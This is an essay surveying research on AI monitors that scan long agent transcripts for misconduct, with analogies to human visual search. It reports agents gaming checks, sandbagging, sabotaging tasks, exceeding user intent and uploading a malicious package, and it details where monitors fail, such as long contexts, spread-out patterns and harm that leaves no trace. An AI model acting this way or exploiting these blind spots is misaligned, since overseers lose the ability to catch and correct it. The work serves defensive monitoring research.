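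The strongest models kept almost all of this gain when general descriptions replaced the names of commands and tools in the examples, so they weren't simply matching those names. The tool calls were synthetic, though, and only 252 counted as harmless.

Having many categories also increases false alarms. If each of 23 rules wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions, and the errors are independent, the rules together will flag about 21% of them.

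Investigators can sometimes search for a specific marker instead of a category. In September 2026, Anthropic described how it had searched for cases in which its models broke into real systems during tests. It first scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, then had Claude review the 9.2 million (1.9%) that the scan flagged. The scan ruled out most transcripts before close inspection, as colour rules out most items in Wolfe's search for a purple 2. This works only if every target carries the marker. An earlier search by AI agents had overlooked a set of transcripts with internet access, one of which contained a break-in.

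### Absent targets, lookalikes and judgement

Most transcripts may contain no target. In March 2026, *How we monitor internal coding agents* reported that OpenAI's monitor covered 99.9% of the company's internal coding traffic. The monitor had found misconduct, such as attempts to upload files to the public internet, but no real case of sabotage or scheming. When targets are that rare, even a low false positive rate can produce more false alarms than detections.

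An agent transcript also contains many harmless actions that resemble harmful ones. Coding agents delete files, change settings and send data as part of ordinary work, and a harmful deletion may use the same command as a harmless one. Beno's test includes such lookalikes, among them a trial run that deletes nothing and a deletion that appears only in a note.

A monitor that finds the right action still has to judge it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor that checks a coding agent's riskier actions before they run. It has more than twenty rules about what to block, and it sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data to outsiders. But it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted.

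In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up some proposed changes has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. These were failures of judgement rather than search, although there were only about nine misses in total (17% of 52 cases).

A tester could try to turn the judgement back into a retrieval task by asking the monitor to quote its evidence. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 22 models and 3,010 samples, half of them misconduct and half matching harmless versions. When monitors had to quote evidence for each accusation, they missed fewer open violations of safety rules, but false alarms rose sharply. Requiring quotations helped little when a hint in the prompt had swayed a model's reasoning, perhaps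 because that kind of misconduct is spread through the text and no single passage proves it.

### Four kinds of target

Harmful conduct can be easy or hard to find for different reasons. The table lists four things that could go wrong if a community centre had an agent organise its summer fair.

| Target | Example | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Odd action | While booking stalls, the agent translates the tea rota into Latin. | The action and its surroundings |
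| Broken instruction | The organiser says at the start to keep the main lawn empty. Two hundred steps later, the agent books a puppet show there. | The action and one earlier message |
| Spread-out pattern | The budget for bunting is £100. During the day, the agent places six orders of £30. | The orders added together |
| Hidden conduct | The agent has to draw a raffle ticket at random. It announces ticket 17, which it would have chosen every time. | Nothing in the transcript |

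Detecting the odd action is like pop-out. Nothing else in the transcript resembles the Latin rota, so a monitor could pick it out without a rule about Latin. Oddness can suggest where to look, but the monitor still has to judge whether the action is harmful. It would also miss harmful actions that look ordinary if it checked only the odd ones.

Finding the broken instruction is like conjunction search. Many steps book a show or a stall, and others mention the main lawn, perhaps to measure it or arrange for mowing, but only one step books something there. The monitor's task is harder than the visual one because people in a conjunction search know which features to look for, while the monitor has to learn from the transcript that the lawn matters. If the organiser gave 30 instructions and the agent took 1,000 steps, 30,000 pairs of instruction and step might conflict.

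The spread-out pattern doesn't fit either type of search, because no single order is the target. A monitor could inspect all six orders, correctly judge each one harmless, and still miss the overspending. To catch it, the monitor has to keep a running total of what the orders cost.

Hidden conduct fits neither type of search because both depend on the target being in the display. If it isn't there, inspecting every item more carefully can't reveal it.

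Genuine search is defined in terms of passages $x_i$ that meet a condition $\psi$. For the puppet show, the condition applies to a pair, $\psi(x_i, x_j)$, where one passage is the booking and the other is the instruction. For the bunting, it applies to a whole set of passages, $\psi(x_1, \dots, x_k)$. For the raffle, no condition on the text can identify an unfair draw, because the same text could come from a fair one.

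*AgentHazard* (2026) shows that some detectors are bad at finding patterns. It divides harmful tasks into steps that look harmless one at a time, and tests guard models, which are small models trained to flag unsafe text. The best guard model flagged 4% of the tasks from the first step, 22% from the first three steps, and 27% from all the steps. Size made little difference for another guard model, whose three versions, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, did almost equally badly on the full set of steps. However, the guard models saw only descriptions of the steps, not what an agent did, and today's leading models might do much better.

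How much history a monitor needs also depends on the target. In *StepShield* (2026), a model judged an agent's latest step. Its recall was 58% when it saw only that step, 62% when it also saw the previous five, and 60% when it also saw all earlier steps. These small differences, from transcripts of at most 20 steps, suggest that most of the misconduct in this test was recognisable from nearby text. A five-step window would be useless for the puppet show, because the instruction is 200 steps back.

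### The bank-transfer experiment

*Paranoid Monitors* (Yang, Muhamed et al., 2026) tested broken instructions and a spread-out pattern in transcripts of different lengths. It started from a task in *SHADE-Arena*, a 2025 set of tests in which agents try to complete a hidden harmful task alongside an ordinary one. The best monitor in the 2025 tests had an AUC of 0.87, meaning it would score a randomly chosen harmful transcript above a randomly chosen harmless one 87% of the time.

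In the task that Yang, Muhamed and colleagues adapted, the agent reads a user's emails to work out how much she owes her friends, then pays them. They created four tests by adapting tasks from RULER, the extended family of needle tests:

| Test | RULER task it adapts | What the agent does wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Finding a needle | Pays an address one letter different from the one the user gave |
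| Tracking | Following a variable | Pays the wrong person when asked to pay whoever holds a certain role |
| Structuring | Gathering scattered information | Makes several small payments in place of a large one that isn't allowed |
| Constraints | Answering a question among competitors | Spends from a budget category that the user ruled out |

Structuring is a spread-out pattern, and the other three are broken instructions. None of the tests uses an action that is odd in itself.

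The transcripts fell into six length groups, from under 10,000 tokens to over 50,000, and the misconduct came at the beginning, middle or end. Each combination of length and position had 20 transcripts. The researchers made a harmless version of each harmful transcript, either by removing the misconduct or by correcting the detail that was wrong. Seven Claude models, from the 3.5, 4 and 4.5 generations, served as monitors and rated each transcript from 1 (not suspicious) to 5 (extremely suspicious).

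The main measure is the suspicion gap, the difference between the average scores of harmful and harmless transcripts:

$$\Delta = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the whole transcript and looked for anything suspicious, the gap fell to about zero beyond 50,000 tokens. It fell most steeply in the retrieval and structuring tests. In the other two, the gap was small at every length, so length can't explain all of the difficulty. In transcripts of more than 30,000 tokens, monitors sometimes showed what the researchers call paranoia, giving harmless transcripts higher scores than harmful ones.

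A gap of zero does not by itself show paranoia, because a monitor that gives every transcript a 1 has the same gap as one that gives every transcript a 4. A monitor with a small gap can also discriminate well. If harmful transcripts always score 1.2 and harmless ones always score 1.1, the gap is only 0.1, but a threshold between the two scores would separate them perfectly.

### Separating facts from judgement

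Yang and colleagues then split the work into two steps. In the first, a model read the whole transcript and wrote a ledger, a short structured record of the relevant facts. In the second, a model received only the ledger and gave the suspicion score. With Sonnet 4.5 doing both steps, the gap stayed above 1.5 in most tests, even beyond 50,000 tokens. In the constraints test, the ledger widened the gap for all seven models at that length. The weakest model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, gained little on the more complex tests.

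The ledger also prevented refusals. Claude Haiku 4.5 had refused to evaluate any structuring transcript of up to 40,000 tokens, apparently because it treated the task as a request to help with money laundering, but it did not refuse when asked to extract entries from a log. Because that request was worded neutrally, though, the second model sometimes received a list of payments with no sign that anything was wrong with them.

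It is less clear that dividing the work caused the improvement. The single monitor got a general prompt, under which actions without explicit authorisation did not count as suspicious. The model that wrote the ledger got a different prompt for each test, with exact instructions on what to check, such as whether the recipient matched the user's instruction. In three of the four tests, the prompt also required a pass or fail verdict. The two setups therefore differed in what the models were asked to check as well as in the number of stages, and much of the judging happened in the stage meant to record facts.

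The scoring instructions help to put the size of the gain in context. They tell the second model to give about 1 for a pass and 4 for a fail. If the first model's verdict is right with probability $a$ for both harmful and harmless transcripts, the expected gap is

$$\Delta = (1 + 3a) - (4 - 3a) = 6a - 3$$

A gap of 1.5 then corresponds to $a = 0.75$. This is a simplification, since the second model can use the whole scale, but it shows that a monitor can be wrong a quarter of the time and still produce a gap of 1.5.

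A fairer test would add two conditions. In one, a single model would get the specific check and score the whole transcript. In the other, two models would divide the work without knowing which kind of misconduct to expect. If the first condition did as well as the ledger, the gain would come from the specific check.

The groups were also small. If scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference in average scores between 20 harmful and 20 harmless transcripts has a margin of error of about 0.6 points, though comparing matched pairs may reduce it. The ledger's gain is larger than this margin, but a slightly negative gap in one group could be due to chance. The evidence that the gap falls to zero is therefore stronger than the evidence that it becomes negative.

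The researchers lengthened many transcripts by adding blocks of email and file searches. In three of the tests, these additions made up more than half of the tokens in the longest transcripts and clearly changed the mix of actions. They may have made some harmless transcripts look suspicious, because the agent seemed to be searching for no reason. But in the structuring test, the additions made up only 6% of the longest transcripts, so they are unlikely to explain the fall there.

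### When harmful and harmless transcripts look the same

A ledger or a longer context window wouldn't help with the raffle. Suppose there are 100 tickets and the monitor doesn't know which one a dishonest agent favours. If the favourite is equally likely to be any ticket, each number has a 1% chance of being announced whether or not the draw is fair, so the announcement of ticket 17 is no evidence either way.

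In September 2026, Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, stated the general limit. It concerns balanced accuracy, the average of two percentages: the share of harmful transcripts that a monitor flags and the share of harmless ones that it lets through. Suppose the two kinds of transcript have exactly the same distribution. A monitor that flags a fraction $f$ of the harmful ones must then flag the same fraction of the harmless ones, so its balanced accuracy is

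$$\frac{f + (1 - f)}{2} = \frac{1}{2}$$

A stricter or more lenient monitor changes $f$, but the result is always at chance level, regardless of how capable the monitor is or how long the transcripts are.

Real misconduct will often leave some trace, so Xu also works out what happens between no difference and a complete one. Let $F$ be the set of transcripts that a monitor flags, and let $P_1$ and $P_0$ be the probabilities for harmful and harmless transcripts. Then

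$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\big[P_1(F) - P_0(F)\big] \le \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,TV$$

Here $TV$, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the two probabilities over all sets of transcripts. A monitor flags some set of transcripts, so it can't do better than the best possible set. If $TV$ is 0.2, for example, no monitor can exceed 60% accuracy.

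Xu tested nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, as monitors for a service that stores several customers' personal details. When the assistant states a detail, the monitor has to decide whether it belongs to the customer who asked or leaked from someone else's record. Each kind of detail has four interchangeable values. The test draws two and randomly assigns one to the customer, so each value is as likely to appear in a leak as in a correct answer. The models performed at chance, as the theorem requires, including in simulated agent transcripts of 2 to 64 turns, where average accuracy stayed between 49.6% and 50.3%.

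In another version the leak was obvious, because the assistant gave the wrong kind of detail, such as a blood group as a delivery address. A 20-line program scored 100%, but the nine models averaged 60.9%. Telling seven of them to check whether the value was the right kind for the field raised their average from 58.9% to 83.8%. The instruction made no difference when the two kinds of transcript were indistinguishable. Much of the models' failure on the obvious leaks therefore came from not being told what to check, and the same could be true of the single monitor in the bank-transfer experiment.

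### A second run and a rule

Honest and dishonest agents produce the same distribution of single draws but different distributions of pairs, so a second run can reveal a rigged raffle. If the agent announces ticket 17 again, it is probably not drawing at random. A fair draw would repeat the number only once in 100 tries, so a monitor that flags every repeat catches all the dishonest agents and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones, for a balanced accuracy of 99.5%.

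For the leaks, Xu repeated the customer's request after changing the other customer's data. If the answer changes, it must have depended on that data. The rule was to block the answer if the stated value differed between runs and approve it otherwise. The table shows average balanced accuracy with this rule, without it, and with a matching rule for the stored value.

| What the monitor had | Without a rule | With a rule |
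|---|---|---|
| One transcript | 50.5% | 50.4%, imagining a second run |
| Two actual runs | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| The customer's true stored value | 68.2% | 100% |

Imagining the second run didn't help, because the models had no information about its contents. They usually repeated the value they had already seen. The actual second run supplied that information, but many models couldn't use it until they were given the rule.

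A monitor that can compare two runs still needs an exact question. Its rule also has to specify which differences matter, since a model may word the same answer differently each time. Monitors that compared only the requested detail caught 99.7% of leaks in that detail but only 1.4% of leaks in passing remarks. Comparing everything let them catch 90.4% of the leaks in passing remarks, but they also flagged 75.7% of harmless traffic.

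If misconduct changes the probability of an outcome by $\varepsilon$, the number of runs needed to detect the change grows in proportion to $1/\varepsilon^2$, so an effect a tenth as large takes about a hundred times as many runs. For an agent that books venues or sends emails, even one repetition may be impractical outside a simulation.

Xu's test covers a narrow kind of misconduct in synthetic transcripts, and the remedy didn't transfer equally well to every model. In a second test, which looked for answers that changed to agree with the user, two runs and a rule averaged 83.9%, but individual models ranged from 50% to 100%. The theorem is secure, but it doesn't settle whether a real case of sabotage leaves no trace in its transcript, which depends partly on what the transcript includes. For instance, the auto-mode monitor isn't given tool results, so if an agent cancels a job that the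 user never named, the monitor can't determine whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up. Anthropic leaves out the tool results anyway, to protect the monitor from instructions planted in them.

Anthropic used repeated runs to investigate a real incident in which Claude Mythos 5, during a security test, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository while repeatedly stating in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Anthropic found that its monitors for sabotage and recklessness, which read the model's reasoning, would have missed the incident because they would have concluded from that reasoning that no real harm was occurring. Researchers then restarted the model from several points in the transcript and changed the evidence it saw. Making it clearer that the internet was real had little effect on the model's behavior, and only unambiguous proof made it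 stop. This suggests that a sincere belief in the simulation was not the main reason for its actions, a conclusion that would have been hard to reach from the original transcript alone.

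## Monitor accuracy on long transcripts and ways to raise it

Coding agents often produce transcripts of more than 500,000 tokens, but earlier tests of monitors rarely used transcripts longer than 100,000. In May 2026, Sam Martin and Fabien Roger tested monitors on transcripts of realistic length in *Classifier context rot*. Their test is the closest thing to a needle test for monitors. It includes one kind of target that a careful reader would recognise immediately and another that a reader might not flag.

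### Inserted commands and padded transcripts

For the easier test, Martin and Roger took a real, harmless transcript from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and attached a harmful command to one of the agent's commands. The added command either sent some of the user's data to an outside address or downloaded and ran a program.

For the harder test, they used transcripts of an agent maliciously disabling a firewall, taken from MonitorBench, an existing set of monitoring tests. They lengthened each transcript by adding harmless Claude Code transcripts either before it or on both sides.

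An inserted command has no connection with the work around it, like the sandwich sentence in Graham's essays. The firewall step belongs to the same task as the steps next to it. (That whole task is out of place among the unrelated work used as padding, so a monitor might notice where one project ends and another begins. But noticing the join wouldn't tell it which step was harmful.)

The monitors were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Martin and Roger's prompt gave categories of harm and asked for a true-or-false verdict, and they adjusted it for each model until the model flagged fewer than 2% of harmless transcripts. They didn't measure the false positive rate more precisely, so one model may have been readier to flag transcripts than another. Comparisons between lengths for a single model are therefore more reliable than comparisons between models.

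### More misses in longer transcripts

When 800,000 tokens of harmless work came first, the models missed the subtle actions 2 to 30 times as often as in the original transcripts. These ratios don't show how high the miss rates were, since a doubling could be a rise from 1% to 2% or from 40% to 80%. But a miss rate can't exceed 100%, so the model with the thirtyfold increase must have missed 3.3% or less of the subtle actions in the original transcripts.

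The inserted commands were also much harder to find in the long transcripts, and no model caught all of them. This is evidence against a simple version of the salience explanation, in which a model finds whatever is out of place, however long the text. When Martin and Roger ended the transcript right after the inserted command, the models could identify it, so they probably missed it in the full transcripts because they failed to find it, not because they couldn't recognise it as harmful.

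An obviously harmful command may also be less salient than it seems, because it has the same form as many of a coding agent's harmless commands. It differs from them in its address, or in the lack of any reason for it in the task, so it is more like the target of a conjunction search than one that pops out.

Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 also made many errors at about this length on MRCR, the test with eight identical requests, even though that test gave them an exact question. Some of the monitors' misses may therefore come from a general weakness with very long texts. The monitors answered only true or false, so the results can't show whether length made harmful transcripts harder to tell from harmless ones or made the models more reluctant to answer "true".

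### The middle of the transcript

Targets in the middle of a transcript were the hardest to detect. With 500,000 tokens before the firewall transcript and 100,000 after it, a model without extended thinking (written reasoning before the reply) caught 5% of the cases. Opus 4.6 with extended thinking also lost accuracy, but far less.

The prompt may explain part of that difference, because it required the reply to begin with the verdict. A model without extended thinking therefore had to decide in a single forward pass whether anything in more than 600,000 tokens was harmful. With extended thinking, a model could first list the suspicious steps and then compare them. Similarly, GPT-4o could reliably find a number within a given range in a list of 100 entries only when it judged the entries one by one in writing.

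More reasoning usually raised recall, the share of harmful transcripts that a monitor flags. But GPT-5.4's recall didn't improve with a larger reasoning budget on firewall transcripts with padding in front, and Opus 4.6 didn't use the larger budget it was given. Allowing a monitor more reasoning therefore doesn't guarantee that it will search more thoroughly.

### Training and reminders

Martin and Roger's attempts to improve the monitors bear most directly on whether search and the detection of odd text are separate abilities. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1, continuing its training on two sets of new examples. One set contained real transcripts with synthetic one-line attacks inserted. The other contained artificial logs, such as a record of company spending accompanied by a policy on which employees need approval for which purchases. In a separate experiment without training, they followed every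 tool call with a reminder to look for harmful actions.

| Change to the monitor | Inserted commands | Padded firewall transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Training on inserted commands | Much better | No significant improvement |
| Training on artificial logs | Slightly better | Worse |
| A reminder after every tool call | Better | No improvement |

A large gain on one test did not carry over to the other, which suggests that the two tests don't measure a single ability to search long transcripts. Martin and Roger think the training mostly made the model more sensitive to "out-of-place" commands. This would resemble the singleton detection that Bacon and Egeth described, which fails when the target is no longer the only item that stands out.

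However, the model may have learned something narrower than oddness. The training commands were very similar to the test commands, and the prompt was the same, so it could have learned what such commands look like. Inserting odd but harmless commands, such as one that prints a poem, would help test this. The model would be more likely to flag them if it had learned to flag anything odd than if it had learned what data theft looks like. Either way, the training didn't make the monitor reliably better at finding a harmful step that fits its surroundings.

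The three leading models caught the same actions much more often without the padding, so the extra misses can't be explained by monitors finding the firewall step and wrongly judging it legitimate, a mistake that more searching wouldn't fix. The training results are also limited because GPT-4.1 was an old model by then, the training transcripts had a context length of only 65,000 tokens, and a gain too small to be statistically significant may still be real.

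Reminders may help because a model gradually loses track of what it was asked to check. *How Agent Skills Fail under Long Contexts* (2026) describes a related problem in an agent that audits code. The researchers kept the task and its 24 checks the same but varied the amount of surrounding text. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running on GPT-5.4 mini, passed 8 of 10 runs with about 11,000 characters of context and 3 of 10 with about 299,000 characters of relevant material. With so few runs, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. The researchers looked for lost requirements, as well as mistakes in editing and in checking.

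A reminder also puts the instruction next to each command, so the model can compare the two before it reads on. Similarly, when Llama was given the question before a list, it marked each item as a match or not as it read. This comparison would help less with a command that looks fine by itself and is harmful only because of what the user said much earlier.

### Checking at several points

The models could identify an inserted command at the end of a transcript. A monitor can therefore check the whole transcript so far at repeated points as it grows, so that each action is near the end during at least one check. Martin and Roger found that more frequent checks could improve detection.

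The method is expensive. If a transcript has $N$ tokens and the monitor checks it at $k$ evenly spaced points, the total number of tokens it has to read is

$$\frac{N}{k}(1 + 2 + \dots + k) = \frac{N(k+1)}{2}$$

A monitor that rereads a million-token transcript from the start at each of 20 evenly spaced checks reads 10.5 million tokens in total. Checking after each of an agent's 1,000 actions would take about 500 million, which is why Martin and Roger also considered checking after only some of the actions.

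Repeated checks keep the early part of the transcript in the monitor's context, so the monitor can still connect a late action with an early instruction, but they also keep all the earlier passages that resemble what it is meant to detect.

### Twenty messages at a time

A less expensive approach is to cut the transcript into chunks and have the monitor score each one separately. Most of the evidence comes from METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025). METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, collected 10,919 transcripts of agents working on software and research problems. Its staff and contractors labelled misconduct such as reward hacking (breaking a task's rules to get a good score) and sandbagging (deliberately doing worse than the agent could).

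A small 2026 experiment from a 30-hour project sprint used MALT to compare two monitors, both running on GPT-4.1 mini. One read the whole transcript and gave it a score from 0 to 100. The other scored chunks of 20 consecutive messages and used the highest chunk score for the whole transcript. The threshold for flagging was 50.

GPT-4.1 mini has a context window of a million tokens and found the needle at every position in OpenAI's needle test. The transcripts in the experiment had at most 150,000 tokens, yet the monitor that read them whole missed many cases of sandbagging. The table shows the share of those misses that the chunked monitor caught.

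| Type of sandbagging | Misses that the chunked monitor caught |
|---|---|
| Solving only part of the problem, supposedly so that the user learns | About 93% |
| Pretending to be a weaker model | About 86% |
| Refusing the task | About 45% |
| Sabotaging the task | Few |
| Reasoning about aspects of the task that don't matter for solving it | None |
| Giving up early | None |

The chunked monitor also caught everything that the other monitor caught, except for one transcript, and it flagged none of the 293 harmless transcripts.

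A perfect needle score did not guarantee accurate monitoring here, even at a small fraction of the length. Length may not have been the main problem, because chunking helped with the shorter transcripts as well as the longer ones. The sprint team suspects that the signs of sandbagging are concentrated in a few stretches of the transcript and that the rest dilutes them. They didn't test this, and dilution could affect either search or judgement. The monitor might miss the telling messages, or it might find them but not rate the transcript as deceptive because most of it is honest.

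The chunked monitor also had several attempts at each transcript, and only its highest score counted. Running the whole-transcript monitor the same number of times and keeping its highest score would show how much of the gain comes from the extra attempts.

Chunking barely helped detect sabotage, the result that matters most for AI monitors. That result comes from about 50 transcripts in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed an instruction to sabotage its task. The team tried only one monitor model, one chunk size and one threshold, so a stronger model or a different setting might do better. The total failure on the last two types may be partly due to the labels, because METR warns that a model may give up or reason oddly about a task for entirely harmless reasons.

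METR's own monitors also read transcripts in chunks, and each chunk includes the transcript's first five messages. At a false positive rate of 5%, the best of them caught 87% of reward hacking and 78% of sandbagging. METR reports no comparison with monitors that read whole transcripts, so these figures don't show how much chunking helped.

These monitors missed obvious misconduct too. One agent was supposed to make a program run faster, but instead slowed down the clock that measured the program's speed. The change was written out in the agent's code, and the transcript had been cut into shorter pieces. The monitor, OpenAI's o4-mini, still gave the transcript a score of 0 and wrote that the agent had not interfered with timers.

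### False alarms and broken links

Splitting a transcript into chunks reduces the number of lookalikes that a harmful step competes with at once. If a monitor reads 800,000 tokens in 40 equal chunks, each chunk contains about a fortieth of the ordinary steps. This should help if monitors lose accuracy because steps compete for attention, as Liu's experiments with secret codes suggest. But the monitor still has to judge the lookalikes in every chunk, and each chunk is another opportunity for a false alarm.

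If the monitor wrongly flags a harmless chunk with probability $f$, and its errors are independent, the probability that it flags a harmless transcript of $k$ chunks is

$$1 - (1 - f)^k$$

If a monitor wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless chunks and its errors are independent, it will flag about 12% of harmless transcripts that are 25 chunks long. To keep the rate for whole transcripts at 2%, it could flag only 0.08% of harmless chunks. The errors are unlikely to be independent, though, since a project that looks suspicious in one chunk often looks suspicious in the next. If the monitor always flagged either every chunk of a harmless transcript or none, the rate for whole transcripts would stay at 0.5%, so the true rate is between 0.5% and 12%.

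A stricter threshold also causes more misses. Suppose the scores of harmless texts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and harmful texts score $d$ higher on average. The table assumes independent errors and a 2% false positive rate for the whole transcript.

| How the monitor reads the transcript | Harmful text scores higher by | Share of harmful texts above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
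| Whole | 2 | 48% |
| 25 chunks, one of them harmful | 3 | 44% |
| 25 chunks, one of them harmful | 4 | 80% |

The threshold for a single chunk must be 1.1 standard deviations higher than the threshold for a whole transcript, so chunking helps only if isolating the harmful passage raises $d$ by more than that. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a monitor could be better at judging each chunk and still be worse overall. In the sprint experiment, the gain was evidently large enough, at least for the first three types of sandbagging. There were no false alarms among 293 harmless transcripts, but the true rate could still be as high as about 1%.

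The other cost is that chunks separate steps that are harmful only in combination. If the boundaries fall at random, two messages that are $D$ apart end up in the same chunk of $L$ messages with probability

$$1 - \frac{D}{L}$$

as long as $D$ is smaller than $L$. In chunks of 20 messages, two steps that are five messages apart stay together 75% of the time. Steps that are 20 or more apart never do. Overlapping chunks help with short distances but not with long ones.

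In the example of the summer fair, 200 steps separate the instruction about the main lawn from the puppet show that breaks it, so no chunk of 20 messages contains both. METR's method repeats the first five messages in every chunk, so it would keep that instruction alongside the puppet show, but it would not repeat an instruction that the organiser gave halfway through. The six orders of bunting are even harder to catch. Four orders of £30 exceed the £100 budget, but if the agent spreads the orders over a day, each chunk will probably contain one or none.

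Martin and Roger tested only attacks confined to a short stretch of the transcript, and they think attacks spread over many steps could be even harder to detect. Chunking would be the wrong remedy for those attacks. A developer could run one monitor on chunks and another on the whole transcript, though the second would add its own false alarms.

### Quotes for a second model

A monitor can also find the right passage and then fail to act on it. Aether, an AI safety research group, noticed this in data from an earlier study by Arnav and colleagues. Agents in that study solved short Python problems while pursuing a side task, and GPT-4.1 mini monitored them by reading their reasoning and code. The monitor had to give a suspicion score and quote at least five passages in support. It often quoted incriminating passages but still gave a very low score.

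To fix this, Aether passed the quotes and the original problem to a second model, the judge, which gave the final score. The table shows the change in recall, in percentage points, compared with the best monitor from the original study. The false positive rate was 1% throughout. A side task counted as subtle if a monitor that saw only the agent's actions caught it less than half the time.

| Model that picks the quotes | Judge | Subtle side tasks | Other side tasks |
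|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 mini | +18.2 | −0.3 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 | +38.1 | +5.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with reasoning | GPT-4.1 mini | +27.8 | Not tested |

These are corrected figures. A bug in Aether's code had raised the first one to 31.0 points and hidden most of the benefit of a stronger judge.

In the first row, the same model does both jobs, so the gain doesn't come from using a more capable model. Aether found that asking the original monitor for its quotes before its score made no significant difference, and that rewriting its prompt helped much less than adding the judge. A model apparently judges suspicious passages more severely when it sees only those passages than when it has just read a whole argument for why the code makes sense. Part of the gain may still come from the judge's different instructions, which included using the full range of scores.

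Most of the remaining misses were of a different kind. Two side tasks were especially hard to catch: making the code at least twice as long as necessary, and making it behave in a particular way in one unusual case. The first model often left out the passages that mentioned these tasks, so the judge never saw them. Some of these passages were very ordinary. In one transcript, the agent wrote only that it should add comments to explain each step.

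For a monitor of this type,

$$P(\text{catch}) = P(\text{quote}) \times P(\text{judge flags} \mid \text{quote})$$

A better judge can raise only the second factor. If the first model quotes the harmful step in 40% of long transcripts, even a perfect judge will miss the other 60%. Aether's agents wrote an average of about 3,500 to 7,800 tokens, so its results are weak evidence of how the first factor changes with length. The nearest test of this approach on transcripts of more than 50,000 tokens is the ledger that Yang and colleagues used for bank transfers.

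A developer could combine the two remedies by having one model pick quotes from each chunk and another judge all the quotes together. This would give a single verdict for each transcript, and the judge could connect steps from different chunks, but only if the first model had quoted those steps. A booking for a puppet show looks innocent in a chunk that doesn't mention the lawn, so a model looking for suspicious passages would leave it out. The first model would have to record every booking, suspicious or not, which requires knowing in advance that bookings matter.

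### Newer models and synthetic attacks

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of Martin and Roger's tests on the models released since mid-2026. GPT-6 Astra does far better than GPT-5.4 on the longest MRCR conversations, so a general weakness with long texts should now cause fewer misses. It's less clear that better retrieval would help with the firewall transcripts, because the monitor has no exact question to match. Martin and Roger's training improved detection of the inserted commands but produced no significant gain on those transcripts, and progress on MRCR might not carry over to them either.

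The agents are changing as well as the monitors. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) describes tests that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran on leading models before their release. The researchers tracked properties that make it possible to catch an agent doing something undesirable, and found that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than they had expected. A monitor could therefore improve on a fixed set of transcripts while becoming less likely to catch the newest agents.

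The results developers publish don't establish how accurate their monitors are. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the research organisation GovAI, examines how Anthropic and OpenAI check the monitors that review their internal agents. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, transcripts constructed to contain harmful actions. But later filters can discard a flagged transcript before a person sees it, and Anthropic doesn't report how many synthetic attacks reach human review. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees have independently flagged. GovAI points out that this means little if employees notice only the obvious cases. A monitor could then flag all the same transcripts by detecting whatever stands out.

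The way testers generate synthetic attacks can also make them much easier or harder to detect. In AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (November 2026), a single monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on the generation method. This 115-fold range is wider than the largest effect of length that Martin and Roger found. AISI calls it an unsolved problem to show that synthetic attacks resemble the harmful actions an agent would really take.

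The two effects could also interact. With 800,000 tokens of padding, a monitor might still be fairly good at catching attacks that stand out but miss almost all of those that fit their surroundings. A test with only one kind of attack would not reveal this difference. Martin and Roger used two kinds, but these differed in the type of action and the form of the transcript as well as in subtlety. A better test would have agents carry out the same harmful action both clumsily and carefully, and place both versions at the same points in transcripts of the same lengths.

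## Rare targets and the verdict that nothing is there

Kamradt's test always contains a needle, so a model that guesses wrong scores no worse than one that admits it found nothing. When a model audits agent transcripts for sabotage, there is nearly always none to find, and a wrong guess means accusing a harmless agent.

### When to stop looking

People who haven't found their target usually give up before they have looked at everything. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 students who looked for a T or an O among 24 letters. Each target appeared in about 10% of the displays. The students took 4.3 seconds on average to find a target and 7.0 seconds to decide correctly that there was none. By then they had looked directly at only 16 or 17 of the 24 letters.

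They missed 32% of the targets. In just over half of these misses they never looked at the target, and in the rest they looked straight at it without recognising it.

### The prevalence effect

Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed in 2005 that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Their participants searched simulated baggage and missed 7% of the targets when half of the bags contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect.

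Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) compared how well specialists in reading mammograms detected the same cancers when cancer was rare and when it was common. According to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, a summary of the study, the specialists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic, where cancer is rare, and 12% when half of the cases were cancers.

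The rarity of each type of target also matters. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* draws on millions of searches in Airport Scanner, a smartphone baggage-screening game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. However, the rare and common items were different objects, whereas the mammography study compared the same cancers.

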